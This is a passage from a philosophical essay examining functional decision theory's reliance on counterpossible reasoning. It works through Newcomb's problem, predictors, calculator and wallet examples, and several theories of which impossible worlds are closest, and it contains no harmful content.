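Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that an agent doesn't need to say what happens to the atoms when she imagines a different output. They describe the scenarios she imagines as tools for making decisions, like notes on scratch paper, rather than as worlds that exist independently of her. Such notes may leave out a great deal. If hers include only the act, the prediction and the money, she has a practical reason to leave physics alone when she changes the output. However, this doesn't settle whether she should also change the prediction, since someone who used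 the fixed-prediction ordering could write equally short notes.

### The case against fixing the prediction

FDT's defenders exclude the fixed-prediction ordering by requiring all instances of a function to change together. *Cheating Death in Damascus* makes this requirement part of the theory. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, gives a reason for it that does not depend on views about Newcomb's problem. A deterministic procedure always gives the same output on the same input, wherever it runs. Suppose such a procedure *f* in fact outputs *b* on the input *x*. An agent who asks what would happen if *f*(*x*) were *c* is asking about the procedure, which is no more located in her head than in a copy's.

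In the calculator example, suppose that 6288 + 1048 is 3159. On the fixed-prediction ordering, the calculator in Paris displays 3159, while the one in Tokyo, which was working perfectly, still displays 7336. The Tokyo calculator must then have developed a fault or stopped adding, and the supposition gives us no reason to imagine either. This is a good reason to reject the fixed-prediction ordering, whether or not money is at stake.

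The argument has two limits. First, it is itself a deduction from an impossible supposition, so a defender still has to explain why the agent may make this deduction but not the ones that lead to explosion. Second, it concerns things that compute the same function, whereas Newcomb's predictor has only a model of the agent's function. The lockstep ordering puts *q* at 0.01 only if such models change too.

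Taken literally, the requirement may also force too many changes. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill points out that, on most accounts of computation, a physical process runs many algorithms at once. Some part of the US economy might have the same structure as the agent's decision function, and it would then change along with her output. If that change were worth more than $979,000 to her, the lockstep ordering would favor two-boxing after all.

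Excluding the other three orderings does not establish the lockstep ordering, because *q* could have any value from 0 to 1. But with these prizes, a defender does not need to know *q* exactly. Even if the supposition lowered *q* only to one half, two-boxing would be worth $501,000 and the agent should still take one box.

### Can the output change for one problem only?

So far the agent has faced a single decision problem. With two problems, P and P′, she also has to answer a question Schwarz raises, which is whether FDT's output for P′ stays fixed when she supposes a different output for P.

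In one invented problem, P, an FDT agent can take a $20 bill or a $10 bill, and nobody has tried to predict her choice. In another, P′, a stranger who also follows FDT has found the agent's lost wallet, with $100 in it, and is deciding whether to return it. FDT in fact outputs taking the $20 in P and keeping the wallet in P′.

| | Output for P′ stays fixed | Output for P′ changes too |
|---|---|---|
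| Takes the $20 (actual output) | $20 | $20 |
| Takes the $10 | $10 | $10 + $100 = $110 |

If she may hold the output for P′ fixed, she takes the $20. If the stranger returns the wallet in the closest world where FDT outputs taking the $10, then she takes the $10, because doing so yields $110 rather than $20. She would then be choosing the smaller bill because of the benefits of a different act, in a problem she does not face, by someone who knows nothing about her choice. Schwarz warns that FDT will sometimes give this kind of advice if the other outputs cannot be held fixed.

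One can make a case for letting the change spread. FDT outputs taking the $20 because it selects whatever is best for the agent who uses it. The simplest theory that outputs taking the $10 may be one that selects whatever is worst, and a stranger who followed it would return the wallet. But then the agent herself would also have made the worst choice at every earlier point in her life, so a fuller calculation might not come to $110.

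Yudkowsky and Soares hold other outputs fixed in their own calculations. They discuss a version of Newcomb's Problem in which box B is also transparent, so the agent's function has one output for when she sees it full and another for when she sees it empty. When she supposes different outputs for a full box, they keep her probability of two-boxing if she sees an empty one unchanged. They choose to draw the graph this way for that case, but the theory's definition doesn't require it.

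They also say in a footnote that they would prefer agents to choose among policies, where a policy assigns an act to every observation. This would help if P and P′ were both the agent's own. She could then compare all four combinations of acts, which are worth $20, $120, $10 and $110 to her, and the best includes taking the $20. But the stranger has his own goals. If she evaluated his act by her goals, she would conclude that someone following FDT returns the wallet, but he would apply FDT to his own goals and keep it.

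### Does it help to change as little as possible?

The obvious rule of changing as little as possible can pick out different worlds depending on how we count changes. If we count outputs, the smallest change is to FDT's output for P alone, which leaves an odd theory that selects the best act except when someone offers these two bills. If we count changes to the theory's instructions, replacing "best" with "worst" is arguably a smaller change than adding a special exception, yet it alters the theory's outputs almost everywhere.

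Arithmetic has the same difficulty. *Contaminated Worlds Theory* lists five ways in which 6288 + 1048 might not be 7336. In one, addition works normally except for this pair of numbers. If the pair now adds up to 7326, while adding 1047 to 6288 and then adding 1 still gives 7336, a basic law of addition fails. In another, the plus sign stands for a different operation, such as subtraction. The rule is still simple, but nearly every sum has a new answer. In a third, the numeral 1048 refers to some other number, and no fact about numbers changes. Each of these could count as the smallest change, depending on whether we most want to keep individual sums, simple laws or the numbers themselves.

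In Newcomb's Problem, the fixed-prediction ordering preserves more particular facts, while the lockstep ordering preserves the general fact that the predictor's model matches the agent. Topper describes CDT as making the smallest changes to the imagined world, EDT as making large ones, and FDT as falling in between. On that description, an agent who always changed as little as possible would follow CDT. Ordinary English doesn't settle which ordering to use either. Schwarz notes Terry Horgan's point that conditionals about Newcomb's Problem can be read in two ways.

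A defender could stipulate that only the output for P changes and that the outputs for all other inputs stay fixed. The agent would then take the $20. But the verdict can then depend on what counts as the same input. In an example from Schwarz, a woman is deciding whether to have children. She knows that they would make her life miserable, but she would rather exist miserably than not exist. She also has reason to believe that her father followed FDT and faced exactly the same choice. Suppose she values a childless life at 30, a miserable one at 10 and not existing at 0, and that if FDT recommended against having children, there is an 80% chance that she would not exist. Not having children is then worth 0.2 × 30 = 6, which is less than 10, so FDT tells her to have them. If her father's problem was even slightly different, the stipulation holds its output fixed, so she compares 30 with 10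 and doesn't have them. A commenter on Schwarz's post objected that the father's choice can't have been the same, because his own existence did not depend on it as hers does. Schwarz replied that the woman needs only some reason to believe it was the same.

The stipulation creates a bigger problem for one-boxers. An agent's input includes all her beliefs and observations, and a predictor's model of her will rarely match every detail. A model that leaves out the color of the carpet, for instance, is strictly speaking solving a different problem from hers. If its output stays fixed when hers changes, *q* is back at 0.99 and two-boxing has the higher expected payoff, $991,000 to $990,000. To get both the $20 bill and the $1,000,000, an FDT agent needs a rule under which her supposition changes the output for the predictor's slightly inaccurate version of her problem but not the output for the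 stranger with her wallet.

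## Which predictions change when the agent's output changes?

A predictor can foresee an agent's choice without modeling how she reasons. MacAskill gives three examples in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. The predictor might know only the agent's nationality, and that Scots tend to one-box while the English tend to two-box. It might know how she has acted in the past. Or it might have painted the transparent box green, knowing that green is her favorite color and that she will struggle to leave the box behind. None of these predictors runs a copy of her decision function, so the rule that all copies change together does not cover them.

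MacAskill thinks most ways of predicting a choice are like this. On the most natural reading of FDT, the link between nationality and choice is only a statistical regularity, like the link between smoking and cancer in the smoking lesion problem. An FDT agent would then take both boxes here and in most other versions of Newcomb's Problem, even though the appeal of one-boxing was supposed to be a reason to adopt the theory. A defender who insists that the prediction does depend on the agent's output faces the "promissory note" charge instead.

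Demski suggested accepting the two-boxing. MacAskill answered that the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on whether the predictor used a simulation.

That answer is less convincing if the agent knows her own nationality. Suppose she is English and knows that the predictor fills box B for all Scots and for nobody else. Her box is empty, and she gets nothing if she takes it alone. As a commenter on MacAskill's post pointed out, even EDT might recommend two-boxing here, since she would learn nothing new about the box from the fact that an English person has one-boxed. The green paint is similar, because she can see the box and presumably knows which colors she likes. The intuition for one-boxing is much stronger when she doesn't know what the predictor knows about her.

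Past behavior is harder to set aside. Suppose the predictor has watched the agent face Newcomb's boxes ten times and expects her to do the same again. If she has had the same decision function all along, that function produced the behavior the predictor saw. But her input was different each time, if only because she remembered more earlier games. Whether supposing a different output today changes the prediction therefore depends on whether it also changes her outputs for those earlier inputs. This is Schwarz's question about what she may hold fixed, and a rule about exact copies does not answer it.

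### How large a change is enough?

With Newcomb's payoffs, a very weak dependence is enough to favor one-boxing. Let *r* be the probability that box B is full if her function outputs one-boxing, and let *q*, as before, be the probability that it is full if her function outputs two-boxing. One-boxing has the higher expected utility when

*r* × $1,000,000 > $1,000 + *q* × $1,000,000

which simplifies to

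*r* − *q* > 0.001

The agent only needs to know whether the supposition shifts the chance of a full box by more than one in a thousand, not what either probability is. In general, the threshold is the amount in the transparent box divided by the amount that may be in the opaque one. In Bentham's Bulldog's version, with $1,000 and $2,000, it is 0.5.

MacAskill notes that a predictor only has to do better than chance to create a Newcomb problem. Suppose a predictor is right 51% of the time about one-boxers and two-boxers alike, and suppose its predictions would have been just as accurate had the agent's output been different. One-boxing is then worth $510,000 on average and two-boxing $491,000. Under the same assumption, one-boxing is better whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%. But if the prediction would have been the same whatever the agent's output, the agent should two-box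 even if the predictor is right 99% of the time.

In his comments on MacAskill's draft, Demski describes a case where other people's choices depend only weakly on the agent's. The agent is a Scot who two-boxes, and 10% of Scots grew up reading a fairy tale that partly explains her choice. Demski suggests that if she had one-boxed, quite possibly those 10% would have one-boxed too. He adds that this change may be too small to change the predictor's decision.

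Whether her supposition raises the probability of a full box enough to justify one-boxing depends on how the predictor uses the statistics. Suppose the predictor fills the box for every Scot if at least half of all Scots one-box. If her supposition raises the share of one-boxers from 30% to 40%, the box stays empty and she should two-box. If it raises the share from 45% to 55%, the box goes from empty to full. When she doesn't know the share, a ten-point rise increases the probability of a full box by her probability that the share starts between 40% and 50%, so she should two-box only if she is at least 99.9% sure that it starts outside that range.

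Suppose instead that the predictor fills a Scot's box with a probability equal to the share of Scots who one-box. The shift is then 0.1, a hundred times the threshold. She should one-box if even two Scots in a thousand change with her, and two-box if none do. Two orderings of impossible worlds could be alike in almost every respect and still differ on whether those two people change with her. The low threshold makes one-boxing easier to defend when there is clearly some dependence, but a defender also has to be right about very slight dependences. Demski offers the fairy tale only as a possibility, and he gives no rule for deciding whether its readers, her classmates or nobody would change with her.

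### The appointment book and the eye color

Two passages in *Cheating Death in Damascus* show how hard it is to find a rule for which predictions change when the agent's output changes. In the story behind the title, Death tells an agent in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. Death has already predicted which city she will be in, and will go there.

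Death might run a copy of the agent's decision procedure, but Levinstein and Soares say he might instead consult an appointment book that lists where she will be on any given day. If she thinks the book is reliable, they argue, then in her view its contents depend on her decision procedure, and it lists "Damascus" because that procedure outputs staying. They hold that the same is true of reliable predictors generally, whatever method they use.

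Later, Levinstein and Soares discuss a predictor who looks only at eye color. Suppose 99% of blue-eyed people two-box, and the agent knows that she has blue eyes and that the predictor uses nothing else. They say she will see no dependence between her output and the prediction, so she will two-box. Yet this predictor is right about 99% of blue-eyed people, which matches the predictor's record in the standard problem, so something other than reliability must distinguish the eye-color case from the case of the book.

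Similarity might determine which predictions change, since Levinstein and Soares want a decent but imperfect approximation of the agent to change along with her. One way to measure similarity is by how often two algorithms give the same answer. The rule "expect two-boxing from anyone with blue eyes" agrees with blue-eyed people 99% of the time, so by this measure it is very similar to their decision procedures, and the eye-color prediction should change too. Another way is to compare the algorithms' steps. Checking someone's eyes is nothing like deliberating, but neither is looking up a date in a book, so neither prediction would depend on the agent by this measure, although both would if we compared answers.

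A defender could consider how the book was written. If the writer worked out each entry by simulating the agent, the writer ran a copy of her decision procedure. If the writer based the entries on eye color, the book should matter no more than the agent's eye color does. Levinstein and Soares don't say where the book came from, and they seem to think it doesn't matter as long as the book is reliable.

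Levinstein and Soares's remark about why the entry reads "Damascus" suggests a more promising principle. Perhaps a prediction depends on the agent's output when that output helps to explain the evidence behind the prediction. Her choosing to stay explains the entry, but her two-boxing does not explain why her eyes are blue. The principle also fits what they say about a button that would kill all psychopaths, which the agent is confident only a psychopath would press. On the reading they find most natural, she should suppose that if she pressed it she would be a psychopath, even if people are born one way or the other, because being a psychopath consists in being disposed to do such things. Having blue eyes does not consist in being disposed to choose anything.

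The principle sorts these cases correctly, but "explain" can't mean "cause" here, since her present choice caused neither the entry nor the condition she was born with. Instead, what a function outputs has to explain what is written on a page. That is very close to claiming that the writing would have been different if the output had been different, which is what a defender set out to justify.

### Can the agent read the dependence off her probabilities?

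Levinstein and Soares suggest in a footnote that the agent can partly work out from her conditional probabilities which predictions depend on her algorithm, because FDT uses the kind of graph that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed for reasoning about causes.

To see how far this goes, suppose half of all people have blue eyes and half have brown. 99% of the blue-eyed two-box, 99% of the brown-eyed one-box, and the predictor fills box B for anyone with brown eyes. An agent who has never found out her eye color gets the following figures:

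P(full | she one-boxes) = 0.99

P(full | she two-boxes) = 0.01

She would get the same figures for a predictor who simulates her with 99% accuracy. Suppose she then looks in a mirror and sees that her eyes are blue. For the eye-color predictor, both probabilities drop to zero and her act gives her no further evidence about the box, but for the simulator, the probabilities stay the same. So she can use conditional probabilities to distinguish the two predictors, provided she includes eye color among her variables.

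However, if she learned the result of the simulation, it would play the same part in her probabilities as her eye color. Given that her simulated self two-boxed, box B is empty whatever she does. She might draw one graph with arrows from eye color to her output and to the box, and another with arrows from her output to the simulation and from the simulation to the box. In both graphs, once she knows the middle variable (her eye color or the simulation's result), the contents of the box give her no further evidence about her output, so graphs of these two shapes can fit the same probabilities. Yet FDT recommends two-boxing on the first and one-boxing on the second. To choose between them, she must already know that the simulation depends on her output and her eye color does not.

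Considering more variables would help show which predictions change with the agent's output. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a thought experiment in which someone offers a CDT agent a binding commitment to one-box before the predictor has made the prediction. She eagerly accepts because the commitment will cause the predictor to expect one-boxing. Committing not to smoke would not help her in the smoking lesion problem, nor would committing to one-box help against a predictor who looks only at her eyes. We can therefore test whether changing her dispositions beforehand would have changed the prediction, without supposing anything impossible. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* similarly recommends randomised trials to find out whether a predictor tracks people's decisions or only something correlated with them, such as a gene.

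These tests work well for exposing an eye-color predictor, but they don't cover everything FDT's defenders want covered. Levinstein and Soares allow predictions made before the agent was born, when she could not have committed herself to anything. In the prisoner's dilemma against a twin, a commitment that binds one twin does not bind the other, though under FDT each should cooperate. And a trial compares different people, or the same person on different occasions, so it can't show what would have happened if one deterministic function had given a different output on one input. To extrapolate from the trial to her own case, the agent needs some view about what else changes when she supposes that her output is different.

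### Does it matter if the verdict switches suddenly?

MacAskill also objects that FDT draws a sharp line where none exists. He imagines a physical condition, similar to the lesion, that tends to make people one-box and also tends to put money in their opaque boxes. No one is predicting anything, so FDT recommends two-boxing. Then he adds a person who inspects the condition and puts money in the box if the condition will lead someone to one-box. He presumes that FDT's defenders would now recommend one-boxing, and asks why it should matter so much that the influence passes through a person, who may barely understand what she is doing.

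Vaniver, a commenter who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and edited *Cheating Death in Damascus*, replied under the post that the extra person makes no difference. In the simplest graph, the condition influences the agent's decision and does not depend on it, so she should two-box with or without that person. This seems right, since the extra person is in the same position as the predictor who looks at eyes.

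MacAskill's other version of the argument avoids this reply. He imagines a long series of Newcomb problems in which the condition gradually becomes more complicated and agent-like, until it is a full predictor. FDT recommends two-boxing at the start of the series and one-boxing at the end, so a tiny physical change somewhere in between must reverse its recommendation. MacAskill finds this very implausible.

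Demski and Vaniver both answer that any theory that tells people to pick the best option will sometimes switch its recommendation suddenly. In Vaniver's example, a traveler is choosing between two hotels. If the price of the more expensive one gradually falls, at some point she will abruptly switch to it. Demski adds that CDT's recommendation can change just as suddenly when a small adjustment to a coin alters the chance that an act has a certain effect.

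This is a good answer if dependence comes in degrees. The advantage of one-boxing is (*r* − *q*) × $1,000,000 − $1,000. If the shift *r* − *q* rises smoothly from 0 to 0.98 along MacAskill's series, the recommended act changes when the shift passes 0.001. At that point the two acts are worth almost exactly the same, as the traveler's options are when the hotel prices cross. But if dependence is all or nothing, the shift goes from 0 to 0.98 in a single step, and the advantage of one-boxing jumps from −$1,000 to $979,000, which has no parallel in the hotel case.

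Even a jump like that is not absurd in itself. A tiny movement of a loose wire can determine whether a switch turns on a light, and therefore whether CDT advises someone who wants light to flip the switch. We accept this because we know why current flows in one case and not in the other. FDT's defenders need either a comparable explanation of where dependence stops or a measure of similarity on which dependence weakens gradually.

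The switches are expected in *Pragmatic FDT*, and there are more of them. The agent two-boxes against a predictor who goes by nationality, and usually two-boxes against a shrewd human who relies on gut instinct. She one-boxes against a perfect simulator. If she is clever enough to tell whether she is in the simulation, she one-boxes inside it and two-boxes outside. On this view, the verdict changes with what the agent can get from the predictor by choosing differently.

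### Two calculators and the US economy

So far, the uncertain cases have been ones where the predictor does not compute the agent's function. MacAskill argues that there is no fact about which predictors compute that function.

MacAskill compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that is identical except that its minus signs are reversed. Asked for 6288 + 1048, the foreign calculator displays −7336, and asked for 5 − 8, it displays 3. If the minus sign means there what it means here, the foreign calculator computes the negative of the right answer, which is a different function. If people there use the sign for positive numbers and leave it off negative ones, the two calculators compute the same function in different notations. MacAskill thinks there is no fact about which function either device really computes beyond its physical makeup and how we interpret it. Likewise, whether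 a predictor's simulation runs the agent's algorithm would depend on how we interpret its outputs, and she should one-box if it does and two-box if it doesn't.

The usual reply is that the calculators are the same up to relabelling. One commenter on the post compared the agent to a simulation that outputs its choices in French. The agent can still ask what follows if she outputs "one-box" and the simulation outputs "une boîte". The reply is convincing for this example because, whatever we call the two functions, someone who supposes that the ordinary calculator displays 7326 should suppose that the foreign one displays −7326. Which reading matters depends on how the predictor uses the simulation's output. If a signal from the simulation leads the predictor to fill the box, that signal counts as one-boxing for the agent's purposes.

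If any relabelling is allowed, far too many things compute the agent's function. On a single occasion her function has only two possible outputs, so a coin lying on a table would match her if we labelled heads "one-box" and tails "two-box". Most accounts of computation require only some mapping from physical states to computational ones, which is why MacAskill worries that part of the US economy might change with her output.

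Stricter requirements on the mapping could exclude such accidents. A reader of Bentham's Bulldog's essay recommends the philosopher David Chalmers's account of when a physical system implements a computation. Chalmers requires the system's parts to be causally organised so that it would go through the right steps from any starting state and on any input, including inputs it never receives. The coin fails this test, and an economy almost certainly would too. But MacAskill could stipulate an economy that passes, and then the agent's choice of boxes would seem to affect national output.

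*Pragmatic FDT* instead ignores any match that the agent can't use. To use one, she would have to know which economic events correspond to one-boxing and how they affect her, and nobody has proposed a plausible match of that kind. Ignoring unusable matches is reasonable for an agent deciding what to do, because she has no reason to let the economy influence her choice if she has no idea whether one-boxing would go with a boom or a slump. But this doesn't answer MacAskill's complaint that the economy would be irrelevant even if she did know.

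Bentham's Bulldog adds a puzzle about people rather than machines. Someone has been psychologically identical to the agent right up to their prisoner's dilemma, and then defects. If the agent defects too, the two run the same algorithm, which is a reason for her to cooperate. But if she cooperates, they run different algorithms, which is a reason to defect, since she does better to defect against a defector. The puzzle disappears if both are deterministic and have the same input, because then she will defect, and when she supposes that she cooperates, she should suppose that the other person does too. The puzzle remains if the two can diverge at the last moment, because someone must then say whether they counted as running the same algorithm before they diverged.

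### Two sources of indeterminacy

Whether a simulation computes the agent's function is a question about the actual world, and it would arise even if nobody supposed anything impossible. The ordering of impossible worlds concerns what else would change if the function's output were different, once we know what computes the function. Someone could answer either question completely without answering the other. For example, everyone agrees that eyes don't compute anyone's decision function, but that alone doesn't settle whether a prediction based on them would change.

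The table shows how the two combine in Newcomb's Problem, with the usual prizes and a predictor who is right 99% of the time.

| What the predictor uses | Only things that compute her function change | Close approximations change too |
|---|---|---|
| Something that computes her function | One-box | One-box |
| A close approximation of it | Two-box | One-box |
| Neither, such as her eye color | Two-box | Two-box |

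The choice between these two orderings makes no difference if we know that the predictor runs an exact copy. If we know that approximations change too, it doesn't matter whether the predictor has a copy or a good approximation. The verdict is unsettled when we know neither, which would usually be the case with real predictors. For example, a human judge of character has something like a model of the agent, but it is unclear what that model computes and how closely it must match the agent for the prediction to change with the agent's output.

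Demski admits that identifying computations is a big challenge for FDT and that a good account must not let the agent's choice affect the US economy. But he says he needs facts about computation anyway, partly to handle uncertainty about which observer one is, for instance when there may be several copies of oneself. He also needs them for the theory of mind. He thinks that whether an organism is suffering depends on what computations are going on in it, whatever it is made of, so there could be no fact about who suffers without facts about computation.

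The argument has some force against anyone who shares Demski's view of the mind. A philosopher who thinks suffering depends on biology can reject it, and Demski acknowledges that MacAskill may take some other position on consciousness. The argument also addresses only whether something computes a given function, which is the difference between the rows of the table. An agent who knew every computation in the world would still have to decide whether the Scots who read the fairy tale would have one-boxed if she did.

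## Can a theory of impossible worlds supply the ordering?

Philosophers of language and logic have studied counterpossibles for decades, mostly without decision theory in mind. If one of their theories settles which impossible worlds are closest, a defender of FDT can use it.

To test the theories on Newcomb's Problem, we need to compare only two worlds. Suppose the agent's function in fact outputs one-boxing and box B is full. In both worlds, her function instead outputs two-boxing. In the matching world, the predictor's model also outputs two-boxing, and box B is empty. In the mismatching world, the model still outputs one-boxing, and box B is full. FDT recommends one-boxing under the lockstep ordering, which puts the matching world closer, and two-boxing under the fixed-prediction ordering, which puts the mismatching world closer.

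### If every counterpossible is true

Vacuism, the view that all counterpossibles are true, offers no ordering of impossible worlds for functional decision theory to use. Timothy Williamson's *Counterpossibles* defends vacuism as a consequence of the standard account, on which the truth of "if A were so, C would be so" depends only on which possible worlds make A true and which of those also make C true. An impossible A is true in no possible world, whatever C is, so the account has to make counterpossibles either all true or all false. But "if A were so, A would be so" is surely true for any A, so they are all true.

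The usual objection to vacuism is that many counterpossibles look false. In *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, a longer version of the paper, Williamson considers the claims that if whales were fish, their behavior would differ from their actual behavior, and that if whales were fish, their behavior would be just as it actually is. These claims seem incompatible, but whales presumably could not have been fish, so a vacuist accepts both.

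Williamson thinks opposing conditionals that start from the same impossibility seem to conflict because people rely on a rule of thumb. Once we accept that if A were true, C would be true, we reject any conditional that starts from A and ends in something inconsistent with C. The rule is safe when A is possible, because two such conditionals can't then both be true. It fails only when A is impossible. He compares the sentence "Every dolphin in Oxford has arms and legs", which is true on the standard treatment of "every" because there are no dolphins in Oxford. People want to call it false because they accept that every dolphin in Oxford lacks arms and legs, but that sentence is true for the same reason.

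When an impossible supposition leads to both C and its opposite, the rule creates a race. We accept whichever we reach first and dismiss the other before we get to it. Williamson thinks that believers in impossible worlds mistake the winner of this race for what holds in the closest worlds. (Some proposals for FDT make a theory of the race by ranking consequences by length of proof.)

Williamson's diagnosis fits the dispute over Newcomb's Problem well. Someone who supposes that the function outputs two-boxing, and thinks first about the predictor's model, concludes that box B would be empty, while someone who thinks first about the box, which was there before the agent arrived, concludes that it would be full. If Williamson is right, both conditionals are true, and the two people reached different conclusions because they started from different places, not because either discovered anything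 about which impossible worlds are closest.

We can work out what this would do to FDT's expected utilities when the agent is unsure what her function outputs. Let *p* be her probability that it outputs one-boxing. If it does, one-boxing has its usual value of $990,000. If it doesn't, every conditional about one-boxing is true, and the formula gives the inflated $2,002,000 from before. The same goes for two-boxing:

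EU(one-boxing) = *p* × $990,000 + (1 − *p*) × $2,002,000

EU(two-boxing) = (1 − *p*) × $11,000 + *p* × $2,002,000

If *p* is 0.5, one-boxing comes to $1,496,000 and two-boxing to $1,006,500. If *p* is 0.9, one-boxing comes to $1,091,200 and two-boxing to $1,802,900. The recommendation switches from one-boxing to two-boxing when *p* reaches about 0.66. The more confident she is that she will choose an act, the better the other act looks, because an act she won't choose yields every prize at once.

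The agent might instead use conditional probabilities, asking how probable a full box is given that her function outputs two-boxing. Williamson points out that these fail too if the condition is true in none of the possibilities she considers, because every statement would then have probability 1, and so would its negation. She could avoid this by giving some probability to an output her function can't have, as logical induction allows, but then she is treating the output as evidence.

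A defender of FDT can reply that Williamson's theory is about the English word "would", and that an agent need not deliberate in English conditionals. Or she can deny vacuism, as Berto, French and colleagues do in *Williamson on Counterpossibles*. But a single false counterpossible is enough to refute vacuism, and it need not have anything to do with predictors, so their reply allows that FDT's question may have an answer but doesn't give one. In a note, they call the choice of which similarities should count "a complicated business" even on the standard account, which deals only with possible worlds.

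### Nolan's principle

Nolan holds that for every proposition that can't be true, there is an impossible world where it is true. To keep such worlds from interfering with everyday conditionals, he proposes the Strangeness of Impossibility Condition, which puts every possible world closer to the actual world than any impossible one. So when we judge that kangaroos would fall over if they had no tails, we can ignore worlds where they both have tails and lack them.

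The principle ranks possible worlds against impossible ones, but it doesn't rank any impossible worlds against each other, including the matching and mismatching worlds. Nolan also isn't sure that it always holds. He considers a case where experts adopt a rival logic and it leads to breakthroughs in many fields. It may seem right to say that the rival logic would then turn out to be correct, even though it is still wrong in some possible worlds with the same breakthroughs. He suspects that we sometimes treat a slightly impossible world as closer than a bizarre possible one.

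Nolan's examples help FDT more than his principle does. He thinks a world just like ours except that Hobbes secretly squared the circle is much closer to ours than a world where everything is true. A world where later mathematicians also failed to prove that squaring the circle is impossible may be closer still. So Nolan leans towards letting a change in a mathematical fact spread to people's attempts to work it out. A predictor's model is also an attempt to work out a mathematical fact, the output of the agent's function, so by analogy the model should change when that output does.

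Another of Nolan's examples is harder to apply. If he proved that π was rational and became rich, he would own more than five dollars' worth of property. In the nearest such world, he says, the impossibility is mostly confined to mathematics and perhaps some of our mathematical activity, and everyday facts about finance stay the same. That counts against the collapse ordering. But the predictor's model looks like mathematical activity, while the money in box B looks like an everyday fact about finance. Taken literally, Nolan's remark suggests a third world, where the model outputs two-boxing and the box is full anyway.

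Nolan does not claim to have a rule that settles which impossible worlds are closest. He admits he would struggle to prove his judgments of similarity to a skeptic, and he expects some questions about impossible worlds to have no determinate answer.

### Brogaard and Salerno's count

Few philosophers have tried to say in detail what makes one impossible world closer than another. Baras (2020), in *How Close Are Impossible Worlds?*, examines one of the few attempts, by Berit Brogaard and Joe Salerno. Their rule has two steps:

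1. Of two impossible worlds, the closer is the one containing fewer sentences that contradict the relevant background facts, which the context holds fixed.
2. If the two worlds tie on that count, the closer is the one that preserves more a priori connections, meaning inferences the speaker can draw from one sentence to another without further evidence.

The second step is meant to rule out absurd worlds. For example, if water had not been H₂O, it would still not have been a monkey, and anyone who understands the word "water" can know this without doing experiments.

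Unlike Nolan's principle, this rule can rank the matching and mismatching worlds. The ranking depends on which facts the agent holds fixed:

| Background facts | Contradicted in the matching world | Contradicted in the mismatching world | Closer world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box B is full | 1 | 0 | Mismatching |
| The model's output is the same as the function's | 0 | 1 | Matching |
| Both of these | 1 | 1 | Depends on step 2 |
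| Neither | 0 | 0 | Depends on step 2 |

Step 2 favors the matching world if the agent knows that the predictor runs an exact copy of her function, because she can then infer the copy's output from her own. If the predictor has only a rough model or an appointment book, she can't make that inference a priori, and the two worlds may tie again. In a tie, neither "box B would be full" nor "box B would be empty" is true.

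Adding one fact can also change which world the count ranks as closer. If we add "the predictor put money in box B" to the third row, the matching world contradicts two background facts while the mismatching world contradicts one. The mismatching world is now closer, although the agent learns hardly anything new from the added fact.

Brogaard and Salerno can leave the background facts to context because they want to explain what speakers mean. An agent deciding between one box and two can't do the same, because CDT and FDT disagree about which facts to hold fixed. A CDT agent holds the contents of the box fixed, while an FDT agent holds the accuracy of the model fixed. The rule does give a reason to reject the collapse ordering, since the background facts normally include the laws of nature.

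It is less clear that the rule stops a change in arithmetic from spreading. Williamson has argued that if 5 + 7 were 13, then 5 + 6 would be 12, and so on down until 0 would be 1. Brogaard and Salerno answer that an impossible world need not contain every consequence of what it contains, so each step needs its own justification. But the step from 5 + 7 to 5 + 6 seems at least as a priori as the step from a function to its copy. An FDT agent needs the step to the copy, but it can't accept many of the arithmetic steps without letting the change spread.

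Baras proves that the account has a counterintuitive consequence and finds that a suggested revision has a surprising one. Williamson objects that people do not notice themselves switching to a special standard of closeness when a supposition is impossible.

### Sorting worlds by their logic

Levinstein and Soares cite Bjerring, who argues that the usual impossible worlds are too disorderly. For every sentence, each of these worlds contains that sentence or its negation. Bjerring proves that any such world that is logically inconsistent must break an elementary rule. It contains a sentence and its negation, or "A and B" but not both A and B, or both A and B along with the negation of "A and B".

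This causes trouble when we ask what would be true if a rival logic were correct. Intuitionistic logic, for example, rejects the principle that every statement is either true or false, but it rules out all three of these breaches. If the closest world where it is correct is one of the usual impossible worlds, that world contains a breach. It is then true that the breach would occur if intuitionistic logic were correct. Letting several worlds tie for closest doesn't help, because some true conditionals of the form "if this logic were correct, that breach would not occur" then come out false.

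Bjerring suggests sorting worlds by logic instead. Each world contains everything its contents entail in some particular logic. He adopts a version of Nolan's principle, on which logically possible worlds are closer than logically impossible ones. His Relative Closeness Condition adds that if an antecedent presupposes that a certain logic is correct, worlds governed by that logic are closer than worlds governed by any other. He otherwise leaves closeness largely to intuition and context.

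The FDT agent supposes that a function has a different output from its actual one. This is mathematically false, but a set of sentences can include it and remain logically consistent if it omits enough of the arithmetic that refutes it, so the supposition doesn't require an unusual logic. Bjerring's version of Nolan's principle would therefore count consistent worlds of this kind as closer than the world where everything is true, which gives a defender another reason to reject explosion. But the matching and mismatching worlds can both be consistent in this sense, and Bjerring's conditions leave this pair unranked because they do not rank two worlds governed by the same logic.

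A defender might look for a logic that allows only the inferences FDT needs. Even if somebody found one, FDT would need an independent reason to choose it. A logic chosen only because it yields the inferences we already find intuitive can't justify them, and it gives no guidance where we have no intuitions. FDT would also need an account of what the conditionals mean, so that someone who doubts an inference could check whether it is correct. Nolan raises a further difficulty for using a single logic for all impossible suppositions. We can suppose that this logic is mistaken, for example, and a logic weak enough to cover every such supposition would have hardly any rules left.

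More recently, *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (Huang and Wen 2026) also sorts worlds into layers. The top layer contains worlds that are possible in the fullest sense. Below it are worlds that obey classical logic but violate the nature of things, such as one where gold has atomic number 50, and then "anti-logical" worlds, where logic itself may fail. Instead of an ordering, the system uses a selection function to pick the worlds that matter for a given supposition. The function must pick worlds from the top layer if the supposition is possible in the fullest sense, and worlds that obey classical logic if it is at least logically possible. A stronger version requires the function always to pick at least one world, so that no conditional is true merely for lack of worlds to test it.

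Huang and Wen classify squaring the circle as a logical impossibility, so the FDT agent's supposition presumably belongs in the anti-logical layer too. There, their system requires only that the supposition be true in whatever worlds the function picks. A function can meet this requirement by picking either the matching world or the mismatching one. They prove that their logic is sound and complete, meaning that its rules prove exactly the inferences that hold in all their models. Since box B would be empty in some models and full in others, the rules can't prove either result. They leave the finer structure of the anti-logical worlds to future work.

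### Does the agent need to suppose anything impossible?

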